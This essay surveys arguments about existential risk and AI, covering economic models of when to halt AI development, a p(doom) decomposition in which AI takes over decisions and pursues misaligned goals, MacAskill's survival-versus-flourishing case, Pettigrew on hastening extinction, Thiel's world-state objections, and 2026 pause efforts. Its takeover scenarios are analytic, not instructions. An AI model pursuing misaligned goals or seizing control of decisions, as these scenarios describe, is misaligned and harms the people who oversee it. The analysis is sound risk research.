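As people get richer, extra money benefits them less and they have a better life to lose. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of growth to risk. Consumption has to rise 55-fold before that happens if γ is 1, but only by a little more than half if γ is 2. If the risk were 2% a year, the ratio would be five, and the planner would never start because a year of life is already worth six times a year's consumption at the outset.

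With γ at 2, the benefit of wealth is also limited. Even infinite consumption would make a year of life only about a sixth better than it is today, so the planner would refuse any one-off gamble with an extinction risk above 14%. The planner would accept more risk if AI lengthened lives, because lives would then be on both sides of the trade-off. If AI halved a death rate of 1% a year, and the planner discounted future years by 1% annually, a one-off extinction risk of up to 25% would be acceptable even without any gain in consumption.

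Jones treats extinction as something that happens while AI is running. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, allow for a disaster that comes long afterwards. Their probability of doom combines four others: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p1), that it takes over the important decisions (p2), that its goals are misaligned (p3), and that an AI with good goals at first can't correct them when circumstances change (p4). The total is

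p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the risk of doom is about 19%, and a third of that risk comes from systems that were initially well aligned. But full automation could also let the economy grow at about the pace of computing hardware, historically 20–30% a year.

Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a great deal to remove even a small risk of doom, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if some risk remained. That preference reverses if utility has no ceiling, because enough wealth can then outweigh a chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to make AI safer.

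These results are good evidence for spending more on safety but weaker evidence for a long ban. In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, a world without transformative AI faces no existential risk from AI but also sees no large acceleration in growth. Someone would have to keep the world in that state, and the comparison leaves out the chance that they would do so badly or forever.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

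No government has agreed to a halt. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. At about the same time, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign a treaty.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). They filed in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders. An order in their favor would bind only the companies they sued. Scher and colleagues estimated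 in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Diplomats have sought looser measures than a ban. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. On 23 November 2026, he called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Two weeks earlier, France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the declaration sets no common limits on risk and that neither the US nor China signed it.

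A framework with real powers of inspection could still matter, because Barnett and Scher's immediate request is an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development if governments later decide to. An off switch gets harder to build with time. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to control training, assuming governments would act before any model could do much AI research by itself. They warned that after that point inspectors would also have to monitor how people use existing models, which is far more intrusive. By the end of 2026, AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research.

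## Survival at modest welfare

Suppose governments agree on a halt, end it at the right moment, and get through the century without a plague, a great war or a tyrant. People are free, rich and mostly happy. Their future could still be far less good than it might have been, and they might never notice. MacAskill (2025) argues in the essay series *Better Futures* that humanity may lose more through such a shortfall than through extinction.

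### Survival times flourishing

The opening essay, Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the value of the future without one, as in the bioterrorism example:

expected value = S × F.

S, or survival, covers only this century, and a permanent takeover by AI systems with worthless goals counts against it as much as extinction does. F, or flourishing, is the value of the future as a fraction of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly have. MacAskill thinks S is above 80% and F is below 10%, and he uses 80% and 10% as an illustration.

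The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would raise this to 1 × 0.1, or 10%. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 10%. Perfect flourishing, with the risk unchanged, would raise the total to 80%.

| Survival | Flourishing | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
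| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98 points | 9,801 |
| 80% | 80% | 16 points | 16 points | 1 |

MacAskill gives the first three pairs of figures. The fourth is added here to show how much the comparison depends on the low estimate of flourishing. If a typical surviving civilization gets 80% of what was possible, the two problems are equally large.

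MacAskill also thinks flourishing is more neglected. In his launch post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he estimates that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. Hardly anyone would pay to stop people thousands of years from now from making a subtle moral mistake. A commenter doubted that the public cares so much about survival, because people spend more on their local sports teams than on research into ageing, which will kill most of them.

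### Why a pleasant future might score so low

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the low figure in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay. They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. A best feasible future is about as good as the luckiest one in ten thousand of the ways things could go. A future has a value of 0.1 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

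By this measure, great futures look easy to reach if we trust a reaction that Moorhouse and MacAskill accept is natural but conclude is probably wrong. Most people would prefer the common-sense utopia to a coin toss between something even better and extinction. In that utopia, a hundred billion happy people can live almost as they like, join any of a wide range of cultures, and know that animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Anyone who thinks the coin toss is worse values the common-sense utopia at more than 0.5.

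Their first reason is that people often fail to notice moral catastrophes. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Today, factory farming gives tens of billions of animals a year miserable lives. People with other moral outlooks see different catastrophes. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million deaths a year, many religious people think most of humanity follows the wrong faith, and socialists see alienated workers and extreme inequality. These outlooks can't all be right, but if nearly any one of them is, the present world falls far short of its potential.

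More wealth and freedom wouldn't necessarily prevent such mistakes. Suppose digital minds can have good or bad lives and vastly outnumber people. If they are legally property, their lives may be much worse than they could have been. If they can vote, they will soon control society, and whatever is distinctively valuable about human life may disappear. Or suppose people fill the galaxy with machines that feel constant bliss. This is close to ideal if happiness is all that matters, and close to worthless if a good life also needs friendship, knowledge and achievement. There may be no compromise that does well on every reasonable view.

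Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such factors multiply. Someone with close friends, interesting work and plenty of money may still have a poor life if they are always in pain. In a toy model, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only 0.5^5, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them scores about 0.48. The average future is therefore worth about 6.5% as much as that one-in-a-thousand future, not far from MacAskill's figure of 10%.

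But this result comes almost entirely from multiplying the factors. If value were the average of the same five factors, a typical future would score 0.5 and the best one in a thousand about 0.87, so flourishing would be about 57%. Chronic pain suggests something between multiplying and averaging. Constant pain can ruin a good life, but most people in pain wouldn't say that it makes their friends and work worth nothing.

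### Fussy and easygoing moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it rates only a narrow range of futures as at least half as good as the best, and "easygoing" if it rates many that highly. The fussiest plausible views hold that value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, and a common-sense utopia around one star would achieve far less.

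A ceiling on value helps only if humanity can get near it. Even then, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose it totals the good and the bad separately, applies an equivalent ceiling to each, and then subtracts the bad from the good. If one happy solar system is enough to get halfway to the ceiling on goodness, one miserable solar system gets halfway to the ceiling on badness. A civilization with 10^22 star systems, all wonderful except for one miserable one, would then achieve less than half of the possible value.

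An easygoing view has to subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, which has its own strange consequence. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out many galaxies of happiness, adding one pleasant solar system makes the whole a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. They have shown that easygoing views have awkward implications, but so does a fussy view on which a hundred billion happy people are nearly worthless.

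They also describe a choice between a safe option and an ambitious one. The safe option gives a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table shows the value of both options on three moral views from the essay, where a near-best future counts as 1 and the dystopia is assumed to be the worst feasible future.

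| Moral view | Common-sense utopia | Worst dystopia | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limit on good only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

People can agree on every probability here and still disagree completely about what to do. Someone unsure which of the three views is right needs a common scale to compare them, and the choice of scale also changes the answer. If the scale treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally large on every view, the safe option wins easily. If it gives each view's range of outcomes the same variance, the safe option wins narrowly. If it matches the views in pairs, based on what each pair agrees on, the ambitious option wins by a wide margin.

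Moorhouse and MacAskill add that taking a more valuable gamble may still be wrong if it imposes large risks on other people. This matters a great deal for the ambitious option, which carries a 30% chance of extinction or dystopia.

### What "10% good" leaves out

A commenter in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* says that scoring futures as fractions of the best one has a "missing mood". A tiny fraction sounds like a barren, hollow world but might describe one full of love, art and happiness. In a related point, the launch post suggests that today's rich countries might look to a medieval peasant much like Cockaigne, the land of plenty in medieval myth where nobody aged or went hungry.

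A percentage such as 10% expresses the difference in value between the actual future and no future as a share of the difference between the best future and no future. It doesn't measure how well anyone's life goes. The first difference can be enormous and still be small next to the second, so people who read "10%" as a grade may wrongly conclude that a happy world is expendable.

There is a deeper problem for anyone who can't accept the gambles that the number implies. If someone would always choose a guaranteed happy world over a one-in-nine chance of the best one, on the ground that the guarantee is better, that person values the happy world at more than 10%. A low score is not a measurement that this person has overlooked. It follows only from moral views that recommend the gamble. (Forethought's newsletter post *Is eutopia the default outcome* sets the extinction in the gamble a few hundred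 years away, which removes the fear of one's own death from the comparison. Many people would probably still want the guarantee.)

### Can anyone improve flourishing?

MacAskill regards tractability as the weakest part of the case, so he claims only that flourishing deserves roughly as much priority as survival. With his illustrative numbers, one percentage point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as a point of survival. Work on survival would still be better if a point of survival were more than eight times easier to gain.

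Flourishing may well be harder to make progress on than survival. People know how to make vaccines and filter air, but they don't know which legal rights for digital minds would make the distant future better. One commenter on the launch post wrote that preventing extinction often looks like one of the most robust ways to help. MacAskill replies that AI safety and protection against engineered pandemics also looked hopeless a decade ago, but became tractable because people worked on them. That is a good reason to fund research on flourishing, though it doesn't yet show that the research is likely to succeed.

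Other readers thought he had put the risk too low. The launch post cites two forecasts of human extinction this century, about 1% from expert forecasters and 4% from a prediction website, along with Ord's figure of 16% for all existential catastrophes. A commenter who works on AI alignment answered that no estimate of AI disaster below 10% is defensible once examined in detail, and that people become more pessimistic the longer they study the problem. Others pointed out that pessimists are more likely to enter the field, and that people who reject the arguments have little reason to keep writing about them.

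MacAskill concedes that his argument fails if the risk is very high, but on his own model it would have to be extremely high. If flourishing is at 10% and the risk is 50%, the shortfall in flourishing is still nine times as large a problem as the risk. The two become equal only when the risk reaches 90%. His argument therefore depends far more on the low estimate of flourishing than on the estimate of risk.

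The same commenter argued that survival and flourishing both depend mainly on aligned AI. If so, there is much less need to choose between them. Work that added one percentage point to each would raise the value of the future from 8% to about 8.9%, with most of the gain coming from flourishing. But alignment that only makes an AI system obey its owner might remove the danger of AI takeover while leaving flourishing dependent on the owner's character. MacAskill therefore wants developers to make AI obedient and also give it good values of its own, including a willingness to reflect on them.

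He also suspects that worlds saved from extinction are worse than average. If humanity has to be saved at the last moment, its governments were probably reckless or at odds, and they are likely to manage the aftermath badly too. A commenter replied that competition makes the world dangerous but also drives most of its progress. A world under one ruler might be more likely to survive but less likely to flourish.

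MacAskill says he is torn about this, and offers an argument for central control. If value is the product of many factors, its average is higher when they all go well or badly together, and a single decision-maker can make that happen. In the toy model, five factors that always share the same score have an average product of about 17%, compared with 3% for independent ones. This assumes that the ruler is as likely to be excellent as terrible. If the sort of person who wins such power never scores above one half, the average falls to about 0.5%, which is below the average for independent factors.

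### How long safety would have to last

All these figures concern the risk in a single century. Thorstad's philosophy paper *High risk, low reward* works out what happens if later centuries are just as dangerous. The paper challenges the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value.

In his simplest model, every century has value v and the same extinction risk r, so the future is worth v(1 − r)/r. That equals four centuries like ours at a risk of 20% per century, and 999 at 0.1%.

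Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and changes nothing later. The chance of survival rises by f × r. Those who survive get this century, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

The initial level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it starts at 20% or 2%. Removing all of this century's risk adds only one century's value. That is a great deal of good, but Thorstad notes that one trillionth of it might be worth less than lifting several people out of poverty.

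If the risk stays at 20% per century, more optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing it less than one might expect. If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century like ours. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 such centuries. In the basic model, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century like ours.

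A "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety, makes a large difference. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries like ours, if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
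| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 3 |

Thorstad compares a weekend with a 20% chance of death each day to a year with the same daily chance. Extra protection during the weekend makes sense if a long life follows. Someone facing the year will almost certainly die anyway, so they do better to enjoy their remaining days.

He doubts that ordinary progress will make the world safe enough. Better political unity might make large countries care about all of humanity instead of a twentieth of it, but that is at most a twentyfold gain, and the astronomical case needs far more. He sets aside, as too complicated for the paper, the possibility that AI could put civilization under a single authority able to manage every risk. His doubt about ordinary progress helps explain why a permanently safe order attracts people who care about the far future, since their efforts to protect humanity this century have only modest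 value without a lasting fall in risk.

MacAskill answers with Carl Shulman's comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*. Shulman expects the risk of extinction to fall to almost nothing within a few centuries, because cheap detectors and sterilization will stop germs, settlements in space will survive local disasters, and AI police may enforce bans on weapons for billions of years. A more than 50% chance of reaching such a state is enough to give civilization an extremely long life expectancy. Thorstad's conclusion would require near-certainty that civilization will never reach it.

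The arithmetic supports Shulman. Suppose that this century's risk is 20%, and that afterwards it is equally likely to stay there or drop to 0.01%. If it drops, the later future is worth about 10,000 centuries, so the expected value is about 5,000. Removing a tenth of this century's risk adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving the century, which is worth about 100 centuries, a thousand times the result in the simple model. Even if the chance of lasting safety is only 1%, the same effort is worth about two centuries, or twenty times the simple result. If that safety would last a billion years, the effort is worth about 2,000 centuries, even at the same 1% chance.

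It doesn't follow that humanity should accept safety on any terms. Suppose that a tightly policed world order would certainly last, but that each century under it would be worth a tenth of a century of free life. Choosing it would be better only if a free civilization had less than a 10% chance of becoming equally safe. Anyone who shares Shulman's optimism should therefore reject it. However, his list includes AI police, and one reader of the launch post warned that mass surveillance in the style of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* could also keep humanity alive. Settling space might be a less oppressive way to survive. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of dying out in a century, the chance of all ten dying out in the same century would be about one in ten million. But the risks would not be independent if a hostile AI system could travel between the settlements.

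As with the world government, Thorstad's result doesn't change the balance between survival and flourishing. At a constant 20% risk per century, the future is worth four centuries. Removing this century's risk adds one century, as does making every century 25% better. Removing the risk is therefore still worth as much as raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5%.

### When caution favours extinction

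S × F has a further weakness if some futures are worse than nothing. One commenter on the launch post said that survival is good only if the future is good, and worried about the suffering of wild animals and digital minds. MacAskill agreed with the basic point, though he expects wild animals to be a tiny share of future minds, since the Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth.

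In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022, published in *The Monist* in 2024), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: ten billion people for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or short and happy | 10^11 | about 99% |
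| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

The long, miserable future is the worst kind of stable dystopia. A donor can fund a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or one that works for a peaceful end to humanity and raises the chance of extinction by the same amount. The probabilities of the other outcomes grow or shrink in proportion. Preventing extinction has far higher expected value, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. A donation to prevent extinction adds about a billion years of happy life in expectation.

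Pettigrew then replaces expected value with a theory from the philosopher Lara Buchak, which lets a cautious person give extra weight to worse outcomes. The weight of the best outcome is its probability raised to a power k. If k is 1.5, a probability of 1 in 100,000 gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million. The weight of the worst outcome is 1 minus the chance of avoiding it raised to the same power, which is about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future now gets almost five times as much weight as the happy one, so hastening extinction is the better choice under this theory.

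This takes only moderate caution. With k at 1.5, a birdwatcher would rather see 36 new species for certain than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The order of the two charities reverses when k is about 1.4.

Pettigrew goes further and suggests that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously for others. For example, a mountain guide roped to eight climbers should probably turn back if three of them would want to, even if the other five would go on. Most people dislike risk, and presumably most future people will too, so a donor acting for everyone might have to favour extinction.

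He doesn't recommend this. He thinks many readers will take the result as proof that something is wrong with the moral theory behind it, and says he doesn't know which conclusion to draw. At k = 1.5, the result fails if art, science and other achievements make the happy future a few times better than its happiness alone would. It also fails quite easily if both charities spend part of the money on improving whatever future there is.

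Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject the inference from the guide's case to humanity's. They suggest that the guide should turn back because people shouldn't expose others to serious harm without consent, which explains the case without giving cautious people special weight. They also show that future people's attitudes to risk may give no usable guidance. Suppose a child you have now would face a gamble and grow up timid, while a different child you have later would have a secure life and grow up bold. The timid child's attitude favours the secure life and the bold child's favours the gamble, so whichever child you have, that child's attitude implies that you should have had the other.

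Their more practical reply is that extinction is a poor way to prevent misery. However cautious one is, it is better to achieve a given reduction in the chance of a miserable future by making good or middling futures more likely than by making extinction more likely. Pettigrew's pro-extinction charity raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 but lowers the chance of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. Work against permanent totalitarianism would need to lower that chance by only the same amount to give equal protection, without anyone having to die.

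No one could end humanity peacefully, because a voluntary movement would need every person on Earth to give up having children. The realistic means are war, engineered germs and reckless AI development, all of which could leave survivors in a worse world and make lasting misery more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that some people could still rationally prefer early extinction to late extinction, but deny that these are the available options.

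### Fewer safeguards or more effort elsewhere

After MacAskill clarified his argument, the alignment researcher in the launch discussion concluded that it could be worth *raising* the risk of extinction substantially if that raised flourishing by more. This is correct under the model. If flourishing doubled from 10% to 20%, the overall outcome would be better even if the chance of survival fell from 80% to just above 40%.

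But a low level of flourishing is not by itself a reason to trade survival for more of it. Suppose that dropping a safeguard would lower the chance of survival from 80% to 70%. Flourishing would have to rise by one-seventh to compensate, whatever its current level (from 10% to 11.4%, for example, or from 70% to 80%). Most safeguards, such as air filters or laboratory checks, barely reduce flourishing, so removing them would gain almost nothing. The loss of safety would also be much easier to predict than any moral progress meant to offset it.

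MacAskill's case is about where to put additional effort, and it is a fairly convincing reason to move some of it towards flourishing. He says that duties to people alive today generally favour survival, and that the series leaves out the obvious wish not to die or lose one's family. His goal is "viatopia" rather than any particular utopia. Viatopia is a state from which society can find its own way to a near-best future, and he expects it to have very low existential risk, many moral outlooks and open choices. Someone who wants viatopia therefore needs safeguards that keep those choices open.

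The argument counts only against safeguards that would rule out a near-perfect future. Suppose that a surviving civilization has an 8% chance of reaching such a future and otherwise ends up with about 2% of the possible value. Flourishing then averages about 10%, and a 20% risk of extinction lowers the expected value to about 8%. A permanent order that guaranteed survival but ruled out the near-perfect future would be worth 2%, a quarter as much as taking the risk. A temporary safeguard that removed the same risk and preserved the 8% chance would be worth about 10%.

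## Refusing global safeguards for fear of a world state

Some people oppose even temporary global safeguards because they expect any authority strong enough to prevent a catastrophe to keep its power forever. The best known of them is the investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. Since 2023, Thiel has made this case in talks about the Antichrist, who in Christian prophecy deceives humanity shortly before the end of the world. Thiel says the Antichrist could be a system or a person, and expects it to take the form of a world state.

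### What Thiel has said

The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?* quotes Thiel's suggestion at Oxford in 2023 that perhaps people should fear "the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon". Thiel also attacked Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world, and read out its four ways of stabilizing civilization as though Bostrom wanted all of them. *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, a forum post, calls the paper "grossly misquoted". The complaint is fair, since Bostrom never recommended all four, though he does think the worst threats would require both intensive policing and global governance.

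Thiel explained his argument most fully in a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024. Two stories from the early 1900s, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, describe a charismatic man who takes over the world, but neither explains convincingly why people let him. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons explain it, because someone who talked constantly about Armageddon could frighten people into accepting a world state that promised "peace and safety". He discussed a 1946 film about the atom bomb whose message was "one world or none", a slogan that makes a world state sound like the only way to survive. The phrase "Antichrist or Armageddon" instead makes both options sound bad, so people look for a third.

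In the first half of the interview, the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, he argues that people should take the apocalyptic potential of nuclear weapons and AI seriously.

Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* (2025) quotes a newspaper's account of recordings of private lectures Thiel gave in San Francisco in September 2025. According to that account, he called the modern Antichrist "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples. He said only a religious argument could inspire the proper response, but that he could also give "a lot of rational reasons" against a world state.

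His July 2026 essay with Sam Wolfe in First Things, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, adds little to those reasons. It is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI's belief that the world was ending. It mentions a "totalitarian peace and safety" that comes before the apocalypse, but doesn't discuss regulating technology.

Without its theology, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People fear technological catastrophe more than tyranny, so fear of catastrophe is the likeliest route to a world state.
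2. Nobody outside a world state could check or replace it, so it would be permanent.
3. Restricting technology would end growth. People would then fight over a fixed amount of wealth, and politics would become more totalitarian.
4. The world should therefore accept more risk from new technology.

Thiel puts the conclusion less bluntly. He told the Hoover Institution that new technologies are dangerous but that "it's even more dangerous not to do them". He said he would worry about both catastrophe and tyranny, but much more about tyranny because "no one's worried about it". That claim is wrong about the people he criticizes. Bostrom lists a permanent world tyranny among the dangers of his own proposals, and Caplan's earlier warning appeared in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Even if nobody were worried, that would be a reason to study tyranny more, but it would not be evidence that a particular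 treaty would cause it.

### From regulation to a world state

D'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* quotes a 2025 interview in which Thiel said that "one-world governance" is people's default political solution to existential risks. Perhaps nearly every plausible route to a world state begins with fear. That wouldn't make fear likely to lead to a world state, just as every lottery winner bought a ticket but a ticket is still very unlikely to win.

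Eighty years of fear of nuclear war have produced treaties rather than a world state. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded and has 193 now. *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that countries carry out the Paris climate agreement through their own legislatures and courts, and that voters can remove the governments responsible. *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (Belfield, 2023), a Cambridge researcher's reply to the Oxford speech, recommends safety tests for high-risk AI, stricter rules for biological laboratories and arms control treaties, none of which requires a world government.

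Thiel has better evidence that rules can spread across the world without a world state. In Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he names tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of an "Antichrist-like system". He has also said that much of the world defers to American regulators on new drugs and nuclear reactors. To the extent that it does, one regulator's mistake can delay a useful invention almost everywhere. Such delays do harm, but far less than a regime that nobody can overthrow.

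Suppose a treaty lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The table shows roughly how much it could raise the chance of a world state before refusing the treaty became the better choice, assuming the world state brought no extra safety of its own.

| What happens under a world state | Break-even rise in the chance of one |
|---|---|
| It always becomes a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction | 1 point |
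| It does so one time in four (Caplan's guess) | 4 points |
| One time in four, and the tyranny is as bad as a good future is good | 2 points |
| One time in four, but half of these tyrannies end in full recovery | 8 points |

History is too short to prove that the real figure is lower. Suppose there have been twenty major treaties on dangerous technologies since 1945, none of which produced a world state. The rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1 in 22 for the next treaty, or about 4.5%. But this rule starts by assuming that a treaty is as likely as not to create a world state, which is far too pessimistic. For an ordinary treaty with inspections and a narrow purpose, a chance well below 1% seems more reasonable.

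Thiel's argument is stronger against agreements that create broad powers and do little for safety. If a treaty lowered the risk of extinction by only a hundredth of a point, a hundredth of the increases in the table would justify refusing it. He also doubts that officials could leave most decisions to local governments, because nuclear weapons or AI would have to be controlled centrally. To stop everyone from programming AI, he says, an authority would have to monitor "every keystroke everywhere". Such monitoring would be necessary only if people could build dangerous AI without large clusters of chips, and the proposed halt treaties assume they can't.

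His advice on trade treaties is more practical. He wants negotiators who don't believe in free trade, because a believer assumes everything will work out and neglects the details. Governments could likewise include someone who distrusts world government on the team negotiating a safety treaty. This would be a very small change, and they could still sign the treaty.

### Permanence and stagnation

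Thiel says that a world state would be a power "with no check", and compares it to an East Germany that nobody could leave. Caplan and Somin feared one for similar reasons. But the strongest argument that such a state could be permanent relies on advanced AI to remove a regime's internal dangers, and in 2025 Thiel said that he expected AI to matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s. If he is right, a world state would lack the tools most likely to make it permanent, and the world would also lose less by giving up AI. If he is underestimating AI, a permanent tyranny is easier to build, but the catastrophes that safeguards are supposed to prevent are also easier to cause.

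In the religious version, the world state is temporary. Thiel says that in the biblical accounts it comes first, "still goes haywire", and ends in Armageddon. The First Things essay quotes Kant as saying that the Antichrist's regime would be short. A short tyranny followed by a catastrophe would be terrible, but it involves no trade-off, because people would lose their freedom without avoiding the catastrophe. The disagreement is then about whether safeguards work, which one has to examine case by case. The Montreal Protocol, for example, did work.

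Thiel presents the claim about stagnation as an intuition. In the Catholic Herald's (2026) reconstruction of the reasoning, new technology keeps renewing the structures that divide power among several countries, and without it the world would fall under a single power. The evidence is mixed at best. In another Hoover Institution interview, Thiel says that around 1970 people suddenly realized they could blow up the world many times over, and he thinks this slowed progress. If so, the rich democracies have had half a century of slower progress without becoming totalitarian, though they did still grow.

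Growth doesn't reliably prevent conflict either. Thiel himself likes to cite Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion*, a 1910 bestseller that, in Thiel's summary, argued that trade and finance had made a world war impossible. Angell wrote after decades of rapid growth and invention, and the First World War began four years later.

Very few safeguards would stop growth. Even the draft treaty to halt superintelligence would not restrict most of medicine and engineering. The premise hardly applies to a government that inspects laboratories rather than trying to stop all technological progress.

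### Disasters also concentrate power

*Reason* connects Thiel's warning with the historian Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a book about how crises enlarge the state. But these crises include actual disasters as well as feared ones. Thiel complains that it has become hard to hide one's money since the Patriot Act, which was a response to the attacks of September 2001, not to a warning about the distant future. Bostrom similarly expects the public to demand intense surveillance once several cities have been destroyed.

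Refusing safeguards could therefore make tyranny more likely. Suppose that without them there is a 20% chance this century of a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people but not everyone, and that such a disaster would have a 10% chance of leading to a lasting world tyranny. The risk of tyranny by this route is then 2%. Safeguards that halved the chance of disaster would cut that risk to 1%. Refusing them would make tyranny less likely only if the safeguards themselves added more than one percentage point to the risk, and this comparison doesn't count the lives they would save.

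Thiel could reply that a government that already had inspectors and cameras would go further after a disaster than one starting from nothing. This is a good reason to prefer safeguards that leave little behind for a future dictator to use.

### Thiel's interests

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, argues that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Palantir and the AI companies close to his network benefit from light regulation. Lichtenberg attributes the portrait of the Antichrist as a technology regulator to the First Things essay, but it fits the San Francisco lectures much better. The New Republic says that Thiel warns of a surveillance state while Palantir helps the Trump administration expand government surveillance. Reason notes that the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could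 use Palantir's technology.

Thiel would gain as an investor if people accepted his argument, but that doesn't make any of its premises false. A landlord can be right that rent control discourages building, even though the landlord would profit if everyone believed it. Thiel's motive matters where his argument depends on trusting his judgement, as it does in places, since he describes much of his case against stagnation and a world state as intuition. Other people have less reason to defer to his intuitions when he would gain if they did.

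National governments already buy surveillance tools from private companies such as Palantir, and they don't need a treaty or a fear of extinction to do so. A future tyranny could use those tools whether or not countries had agreed to global safeguards.

Lichtenberg also objects that Thiel's language closes the debate. If the people who regulate AI serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. Fear of a world state, like fear of extinction, can also excuse abuses of power. The historian Robert Fuller told The New Republic that naming an Antichrist creates a "crisis mentality" that people use to justify immoral acts. In his lectures, for example, Thiel speaks favourably of an anti-communism under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse".

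### Accepting extinction risk to save lives now

Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds*, a May 2026 essay, reaches a similar conclusion without any fear of a world state. It argues that nuclear weapons have saved millions of lives by making war between great powers suicidal, and that humanity should accept superintelligence on similar terms. The writer thinks that attempts to align superintelligence may be futile and that it could eventually destroy us all, but also that AI will save enormous numbers of people first and that giving it up could quickly cause more than a billion deaths. The writer lost a cousin to sickle cell anaemia, which gene editing can now treat, and would not have sacrificed the cousin to prevent a disaster that might happen one day.

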